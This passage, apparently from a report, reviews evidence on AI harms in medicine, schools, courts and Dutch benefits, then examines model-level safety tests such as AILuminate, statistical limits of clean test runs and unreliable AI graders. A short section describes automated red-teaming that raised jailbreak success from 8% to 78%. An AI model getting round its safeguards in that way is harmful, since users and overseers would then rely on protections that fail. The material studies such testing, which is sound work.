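The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for the experienced doctors. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if nothing had changed, was 0.69 in the Polish study and 0.93 in the Norwegian one (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). But the two studies measured different things. In the randomized trial that Sánchez cites, much of AI's benefit came from very small adenomas. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny growths without changing the result. The Polish doctors also switched between days with AI and days without, which may lead people to expect help on days when they don't have it.

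Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a "signal", meaning evidence from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That classification seems about right. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, reported long-term learning instead, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

The evidence that AI helps is stronger in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.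 Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to Sánchez, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

These results are compatible with the Polish study because the Swedish trial measured how well radiologists do with AI, while the Polish study measured how well doctors do without it after they have got used to it. A hospital could see both effects at once, and would have to weigh the gain when doctors have AI against the loss when the software fails or a doctor moves to a clinic without it.

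The chance of catching an error also differs within medicine. A mammogram stays on file, and a second radiologist can read it. A colonoscopy usually depends on one doctor watching live video. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have no second reader to check the answer.

### Pupils who get answers instead of practice

The purpose of schoolwork is to gain skills, whereas losing a skill in a clinic is a side effect of using AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning through a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey.

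One group of pupils practised maths with only their notes and textbooks. A second group could also use GPT-4 through an interface like ChatGPT's. A third had a tutor version of GPT-4, which drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of full answers. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

In the practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had never had AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

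In an accounts office, the practice scores would matter most. An employer would be pleased with 48% more correct answers and would hardly care whether the staff could manage without the software. A school wants pupils to be able to do the maths afterwards, so a chatbot that helps the office can harm the class, even when its answers are equally good.

A more accurate model wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving pupils less reason to check an answer. The tutor version prevented the loss by making pupils do more of the work. It didn't improve their exam results, though, so their much better results on practice problems weren't evidence of learning. A developer who measured only how many problems pupils solved would have called both versions a success.

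The experiment took place in one school, over a few sessions, with a model that is now old. A pupil who does badly in one exam can catch up, so the harm was small and easy to repair. The harm would be more serious for someone who relied on a chatbot for years and never took an exam without one. That person would be worse off than the Polish doctors, who at least had a skill to go back to.

### Court cases that never happened

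Language models can invent court decisions, complete with plausible names and dates. This would do no harm in a crime novel. But judges in many legal systems have to follow earlier decisions, so an invented one can affect who wins a case. Lawyers also have a duty not to mislead the court.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers filed arguments citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

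Courts often catch such errors, as they did here, because each side has a strong motive to check the other's work, but they don't always succeed. In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm, a retired judge overseeing part of the case found the authorities cited in a brief persuasive, looked them up and discovered that some didn't exist. He wrote that he had nearly relied on them in an order, and told the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, the trial judge did sign an order that relied on invented cases. An appeal court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. The wife had lost because of the invented cases, though she had no say in how her former husband's lawyer did research.

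That same month, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings and, at worst, referral to the police. In one case before it, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on that research.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving invented material of this kind. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. The total doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it omits fake citations that nobody noticed and will rise as judges become more alert. Many entries involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

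### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The most serious of the four cases involved a risk-scoring model rather than a chatbot. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used the model to decide which applications officials should examine. The model learned from past cases, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed a high-scoring application were not told why it had scored highly.

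The office's rules determined what happened next. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could lead officials to demand a whole year's allowance back, and families often owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and could refuse them a payment plan for that reason. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities later recognised many more. Some families lost their homes. Dutch statisticians found that the authorities had placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, but the statisticians couldn't determine how many of those placements the scandal had caused.

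The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies without its help, and they demanded all-or-nothing repayments because of how they read the law. If the same biased model had been used to send parents a polite letter asking for the missing receipt, they would still have suffered discrimination, but most would have spent an evening dealing with the request instead of losing their savings.

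Parents appealed, but for years the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading of the law. It changed its position only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, which could help repay debts but could not undo the years families had spent in poverty. Later that year, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

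The airline in *Mata v. Avianca* had lawyers and a reason to check every citation, whereas a parent facing the tax authority often had no lawyer and no way to see the score. The tax authority's mistakes therefore lasted much longer, even though a wrong repayment demand does far more damage than a fake citation that someone spots within weeks.

We can learn little from a scoring model from 2013 about what current AI systems can do, but more about benefits offices, where claimants still bear the consequences of an error and may still struggle to contest it.

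### Which sectors do experts consider most vulnerable?

Four cases can't show which sectors are most at risk overall. To find out, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

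Experts rated information (which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts were mostly rated 2 or 3. The experts agreed most about which sectors were the most and least vulnerable.

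They also rated how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and so did the group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI decisions got only 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability.

A developer who improves a model protects every sector at once, as Saeri and colleagues point out, whereas a hospital protects only its own patients. Improving the model fixes only some faults, though, so the emphasis on developers doesn't rule out a sectoral approach. A model that never invented court decisions would help every court, but it wouldn't have helped the Turkish pupils, whose problem was that the chatbot did their work for them. The experts also gave organizations that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

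MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, says that sectors tend to face overlapping risks rather than each having a unique set. We would expect this if the same faults occur in every sector and the sector determines their consequences. Saeri and colleagues say in their introduction that one technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another, but their survey didn't test this.

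Expert ratings measure what experts believe about harm, not how much harm has occurred. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that 79% of their respondents came from Europe or North America. A bigger problem for comparing sectors is that the experts qualified through their work on AI. An AI expert can know a lot about how models fail without knowing whether a hospital has its scans read a second time or how long a benefits appeal takes.

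The 14 categories are also very broad. MIT puts courts in public administration, together with the police and fire services, but law firms in professional services. A fake citation in a lawyer's court filing therefore involves both sectors. MIT puts "welfare services" under health care but social service agencies under public administration, so it isn't obvious where the Dutch scandal belongs.

The term "vulnerable" can also mislead. For organizations and people, the survey defined vulnerability by how exposed they are to AI and how badly the risk would harm them. If the experts applied the same definition to sectors, they were partly rating how much AI could hurt a bank or a ministry, rather than the people who depend on it. The Dutch tax authority survived the scandal, but parents lost their homes. Rating harm to the institution might help explain why the experts rated public administration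 less vulnerable than many other sectors to most risks.

In the study, overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when experts named the three risks that concerned them most. This is the risk closest to what went wrong in the Turkish school and in the courts. The severity scale ran up to catastrophes such as a million deaths, and it had no obvious place for harms such as a generation failing to learn algebra. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the scale didn't capture.

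### Do sector regulators already handle these failures?

A sceptic could call all four cases ordinary failures involving a new tool. Citing cases without reading them was negligent long before ChatGPT, and pupils have always copied homework. Medicine, law, education and government all have bodies that deal with bad work and know their sectors far better than an AI safety institute does.

Sector regulators also cover more than physical injury. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes the purposes of several UK regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority protects customers and promotes competition as well as keeping the financial system stable. The energy regulator must make sure companies treat vulnerable people fairly. The institute offers these bodies as models for governing AI. A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude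 that the harms AI does in each sector should be left to that sector's regulator.

The courts are the best example for sceptics, because judges have punished lawyers for fake citations under existing rules, without needing a law on AI. But such cases have continued, and fining lawyers does not stop people who represent themselves from submitting fake citations.

Medicine is a less clear case. A regulator that approves a colonoscopy tool will want evidence that it finds adenomas, which such tools do. If the Polish researchers are right, the harm occurred on days when the tool was off, so it wouldn't appear as a defect in the product. However, clinics already track detection rates and could report them separately for examinations with and without AI. That would be a small change, which supports the sceptic's view that the necessary expertise already exists.

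Schools have no obvious equivalent. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers some AI in education, but a pupil who opens a general chatbot at home is using a tool that no school has chosen and no inspector has seen. Leaving harms to existing institutions is also a poor approach when those institutions are part of the failure. In the Netherlands, a public authority did the harm, and the court that should have corrected it agreed with it for years.

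*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares federal documents on AI with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. It covers 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws and proposals. For each risk, the researchers converted each sector's Delphi vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector.

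For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to a score of 1, but only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest gap of any sector. When Hung and colleagues also accounted for how much detail the documents gave, finance and health care had the two largest gaps. National security appeared in 415 documents, public administration in 392, health care in 170 and finance in only 93.

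Most of these gaps are positive because of how the formula works, since a bill about military drones has no reason to mention banks. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank sectors. The scores are also rough because they give a narrow proposal the same weight as a major executive order and rely on a language model to classify the documents.

The collection leaves out most general laws, and this is its most important limitation for the sceptic's argument. Laws on banking supervision, medical negligence and consumer protection apply to AI whether or not they mention it. Finance and health care are already heavily regulated, as Hung and colleagues note, so we can't tell from the study whether a shortage of AI documents means that nobody is dealing with the problem or that nobody needed a new rule.

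Education may deserve more attention than its ranking suggests, because it has less of this older regulation that applies to general chatbots. It appears in 220 of the documents, but only 52 of those describe measures for it in detail. Across all sectors, only 24 documents cover overreliance in detail.

Finding out who would notice each failure, and how soon, is probably a better way to settle the dispute than counting documents. A clinic that separated its detection rates would see a six-point drop within months. If a pupil can't do algebra without a chatbot, a teacher will find out only by setting a test without one.

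## What can a test of the model alone show about harm?

A clinic can notice from its patient records that its doctors are missing more growths. A developer about to release a model has no such records, and can only study what the model does when testers give it questions and tasks. Tests like these, done outside the setting where people will use the model, are called model-level tests. They can show how often a model produces a certain kind of output, and sometimes whether it can do something dangerous. How much harm follows also depends on facts that the testers usually don't have.

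### A safety test, step by step

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, is a useful example because its makers have published most of the procedure. MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes people from universities and companies, runs it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a process that comes down to six steps:

1. **Harms.** A working group chose 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, breaches of privacy, and advice on health, money, law or elections.
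2. **Prompts.** Contractors wrote 1,000 prompts for each hazard. MLCommons keeps these 12,000 prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. Some imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others a user with an excuse, such as being a safety researcher.
3. **Outputs.** Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and records one reply.
4. **Grading.** A panel of AI models labels each reply as breaking the rules or not. People check a small share of the labels.
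5. **Score.** The score is the percentage of replies that break the rules, so 60 bad replies out of 12,000 give 0.5%.
6. **Threshold.** The score becomes one of five grades. "Excellent" requires 0.1% or less. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference score from small, openly available models. A chatbot with at most half the reference rate is "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more is "Poor".

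The rules for advice show how much can depend on the first and fourth steps. Under the grading instructions, a reply about medicine passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is accurate. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose could therefore pass if it adds that the user should consult a doctor, while a correct answer without the disclaimer would fail.

AILuminate also leaves out bias, which is hard to see in a single reply. If a bank's chatbot turned Leila away because of her ethnicity, its reply might still look polite. Testers would have to compare it with the reply to someone who differed from her only in ethnicity.

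Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They also report that the AI graders raise many false alarms, and that the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. MLCommons explains in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade means low risk relative to other models within the tested scope, not freedom from risk.

### Red-teaming and tests of dangerous abilities

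A benchmark's prompts are fixed, but a determined attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. In red-teaming, testers also adapt as they try to draw out harmful behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues describe an automated version by the company PRISM Eval, in which the attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

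Testers who attack a model can prove that it has a weakness, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't find one in the time they had. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes this point against using red-teaming as a guarantee of safety.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to. Testers might set it laboratory-planning problems or ask it to break into a practice computer network. If it fails every task, the developer may argue that it lacks the ability to cause large-scale harm. That argument is only as good as the testers' efforts, since a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones.

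If the model succeeds, someone has to decide what level of success is too high. The leading companies' safety frameworks are supposed to set that level in advance, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### From a score to expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per use, with each possible outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For a model that people use in many settings, it is:

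expected harm per use = the sum, over every c and o, of P(c) × P(o given c) × H(c, o)

Here c is a deployment context, meaning who uses the model, for what, on whom and with what checks, and o is an output. The three terms are:

- P(c), the share of uses that take place in that context
- P(o given c), the probability that the model produces that output there
- H(c, o), the harm that the output does there

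A model-level test estimates only the second term, and only to the extent that its prompts resemble what people type in that context. Testers usually replace H with a pass or fail judged the same way in every context. Their choice of prompts replaces P(c). AILuminate, for example, has 1,000 prompts for every hazard, however common the hazard is in real life.

Suppose that the transcription software invents a sentence in 1% of transcripts, that 90% of its customers make podcasts and 10% are clinics, and that an invented sentence does £1 of harm on average in a podcast and £500 in a medical record. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.01 × £1 plus 0.1 × 0.01 × £500, or about 51p per transcript. If clinics come to make up half of its customers, this rises to about £2.50, even though the software hasn't changed and a test would still give an error rate of 1%.

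Reviewers can matter even more than the mix of customers. A model that gives 100,000 answers with a 1% error rate makes 1,000 errors. About 50 of them get through in an office whose reviewers catch 95% of errors, and 800 in an office whose reviewers catch 20%. To get down to 50 without better reviewers, the second office would need a model that was wrong only once in 1,600 answers.

The terms can also affect each other. Suppose the first office buys a better model that makes only 500 errors, and its reviewers relax and catch 80% of errors instead of 95%. Then 100 errors get through, twice as many as before, although a developer who measured only the model would report that errors had halved.

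### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the result less likely. Testers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. Taking natural logarithms of both sides shows that np is about 3, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

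A limit of 1 in 1,000 isn't very reassuring for a popular product. A chatbot that failed at that rate would fail 10,000 times a day if it answered 10 million questions daily. Showing that the rate was below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A chatbot with no failures on AILuminate's 1,000 self-harm prompts would get the top grade, "Excellent", for that hazard, but its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times the limit for the grade.

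The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the inputs that matter, and that the grader notices every failure. A thousand rewordings of one question count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Clean answers to 3,000 short questions in English prove little about questions in Hindi, or about the end of a two-hour conversation with a distressed teenager. If the grader misses one failure in five, 3,000 clean answers show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 800.

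### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument against relying on tests of the model alone comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, now on the website AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only in a specified context.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never part of the input to the model that writes the email. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

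Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask the same questions about general laboratory work that students and drug companies ask. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They would keep red-teaming, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would also put outsiders in charge of it, because a developer has little reason to discover a danger it can't fix.

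The phishing argument is convincing for a model that sees only one request. It is weaker for an AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, because that agent has most of the context, though a careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts. The essay's claim that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information online is a judgement about the models of early 2024, and models have become much more capable since.

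Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly concerns misuse, despite its broad title, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They say that studying models makes sense for understanding overreliance on faulty medical or legal advice. So the essay gives little reason to stop measuring how often a model invents court cases, though the harm also depends on whether anyone checks the citations.

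### What do safety scores measure?

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, 68% use single exchanges rather than longer conversations, and 79% use a pass-or-fail rate as their main result. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but reclassifying a few disputed cases would not change the overall pattern.

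They mainly criticize test designers for turning the abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, and the answers into a score, without checking that the score still corresponds to harm in the world. For instance, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

They suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the sexual requests were about 120 times as common. The products are roughly one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) These rates still don't measure harm, because an unrefused request for erotic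 fiction may hurt nobody, while one bad reply about self-harm could contribute to a death.

Yu and colleagues roughly estimate that copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform around $10,000 a year. They multiply five numbers, of which only the first comes from a benchmark: the model's failure rate (0.6%), the share of queries that look like attempts to get around its safeguards, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries in a year and the typical damages.

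Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The researchers nevertheless estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such help, and doesn't count actual injuries. It could help a regulator decide where to look first, but the 12.5% rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

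The worry about safetywashing comes from an older finding that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general-ability score, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, and checked how closely various safety scores followed it. Scores on MT-Bench, then a common test of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order. The ability tests correlated with each other at only about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another ability test.

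A safety score that rises with ability can still be useful, since a more capable model may give patients fewer wrong answers. But Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems, though less likely to cause accidents, could do more harm when used maliciously.

### Can AI graders judge harm in context?

Large safety tests rely heavily on AI graders because few organizations can pay people to read 12,000 replies every time a model changes. A hospital or a bank might hope to give such a grader its own rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works.

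Researchers gave 13 AI graders unusual definitions of safety. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even a neutral question about where to find help with self-harm was unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new rules, but they changed only about 5%. When judged by the original rules, the graders were about as accurate without seeing those rules as they were with them.

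The graders seem to have understood the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. They also used new facts well, such as the meaning of recent slang. The difficulty probably came from their training, which had given them a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means. A hospital that gives its policy to an AI grader may therefore get a verdict based on the AI developer's policy.

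Graders also disagree most about replies where the sector matters. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI graders assess two groups of replies. The first group was about violence, crime and similar subjects, and the second gave advice or made decisions in regulated fields such as finance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a reply was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second.

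The graders still agreed on the regulated fields about 74% of the time, but largely because most of them labelled nearly every reply safe. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice. No experts marked the replies, so we can't tell which grader was right. Most of the graders were also cheaper models rather than the best available.

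Better models may not solve the problem, though. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how three frontier models and a psychologist graded mental-health conversations, and found that none of the models was reliable enough to judge safety on its own.

### The case for testing the model

For some outputs, the context hardly matters. Working instructions for making a nerve agent would be dangerous in a school, a bank or a private home. In the formula, H is very large for almost every c, so a developer can try to bring the probability of that output close to zero without first surveying its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions of this kind, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

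They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still choose to block all nude images, because users lose fairly little. Users would lose far more if the developer blocked all emails to stop phishing. So a restriction can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, if few legitimate users need what is blocked.

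Early tests matter most when a developer plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. Narayanan and Kapoor think spotting such accounts is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because investigators can look at hundreds of queries together.

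Developers also control little besides the model, and a better model helps every sector at once. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and it is consistent with the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make.

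The Knight Institute's essay warns that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm overall. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities then built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The comparison supports looking beyond the model, but it doesn't suggest the flood defences were a waste of money.

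A bad test result can be more useful than a good one. If transcription software invents text in 10% of test recordings, a hospital can reject it without putting any patients at risk. If it invents text in 0.1%, the hospital still has to find out who will read the records, and how carefully.

### Building context into tests and training

Some researchers have tried to include the setting where a model is used in their tests. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for bias in nine kinds of use, with 12 datasets. One test changed only the personal details on a CV, such as gender or ethnicity, and checked whether the model still recommended the candidate. A comparison like this could reveal the treatment Leila received, which her own letter would not.

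HALF then gives each result a weight: 3 for severe harm, as in medicine, law, hiring and mental health; 2 for moderate harm, as in education and translation; and 1 for mild harm, as in news summaries and general chatbots. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted average of the fairness results. The weights are a rough estimate of H, the term that most benchmarks leave out.

A model can be fair in one use and biased in another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 out of 1 for fairness in film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental-health tests. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on a fairness score from a test on a different kind of work.

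The weights seem to matter less than Mekky and colleagues suggest. They report that weighting changes the ranking of the models substantially, but their unweighted scores don't match the averages of their results. Claude 4's 12 results average about 60.9, close to its weighted score of 60.7, but they report an unweighted score of 76.3. With plain averages as the unweighted scores, weighting only swaps two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

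Fixed weights also can't capture differences within a sector. General chatbots get the lowest weight, although people sometimes turn to them in a crisis. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are subjective and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the severe group. HALF doesn't measure how many people use a model for each purpose or whether anyone checks its answers.

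In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put context into a model's training instead. They start with a written safety policy, such as a set of rules for legal or financial advice, and have a powerful AI model invent requests that would break the policy. They then compare how the model they are training responds with and without the policy, and select the requests where the policy makes the most difference. Finally, they train the model to respond as if it had been given the policy, even when it hasn't.

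The method worked well on the researchers' tests. On one set of harmful legal requests, the average harmfulness of a small model's replies fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, and on a similar set of financial requests it fell from 4.3 to 2.2. The model still answered almost all the harmless requests and did as well as before on a test of financial knowledge. But the harmfulness was graded by GPT-4o rather than by lawyers or bankers, and all the tests used single exchanges.

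These tests are also about users who ask for something they shouldn't have. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were doing ordinary legal work, looking for relevant court decisions, and the harm came from a false answer they didn't check. A professional policy might require lawyers to read every case before citing it, but training the model on that policy can't make them do so.

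## Do AI systems that pass safety tests still harm people in use?

Some AI systems do well in tests and still serve people badly. Less is known about how often this leads to harm, because few studies follow a system from testing into use, and most of those do not count injuries.

### The same advice for different users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pay off a credit card quickly, and it recommends putting all their spare money towards the balance. That may be good advice for someone with a steady salary and some savings, but it could cause someone with irregular work and nothing set aside to miss next month's rent. A tester who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which kind of user is asking.

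*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety rating of an AI's reply depends on which user the rater has in mind. The researchers wrote general questions based on about 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with work experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support from others. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for an unspecified user and again for particular invented users.

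For an unspecified user, the replies scored about 5, or "safe" on the scale. The same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. For the least vulnerable users, the replies scored 5 or 6, so the rating for an unspecified user was, if anything, slightly too strict for them. In the expected-harm formula, only the possible harm changed, because the replies were the same for every user.

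Real users often mention something about themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts about the user, such as income or debts, to each question. Professionals chose the facts most relevant to safe advice for one version, and regular chatbot users chose the facts they would be most likely to mention for the other. Scores did not differ significantly between the versions, because the two groups mostly picked the same facts. The added facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than when o3 rated the replies without a profile.

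These are ratings of risk, and nobody acted on the advice. Experts did not check o3's ratings either. Because o3 graded all three chatbots, a bias in o3 could produce the same pattern for each, though Kempermann and colleagues take some reassurance from that consistency. A grader told that a user is ill, poor and isolated may mark down almost any advice. The researchers could have checked for this by including replies that doctors or financial advisers considered right for that user.

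Generic advice is very plausibly riskier for vulnerable people, but the two-point drop is a rough estimate. The chatbots also answered only one message each, so the experiment didn't measure how safe their advice would have been if they had first asked a few questions about the user's savings.

### Medical advice that people couldn't use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots by having real users consult them about imaginary illnesses. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms.

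The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose what to do and listed the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

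One problem was that a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and 16 of them began with incomplete information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The bigger loss came at the end, when many participants didn't list a relevant condition even though the chatbot had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions.

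The chatbots made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

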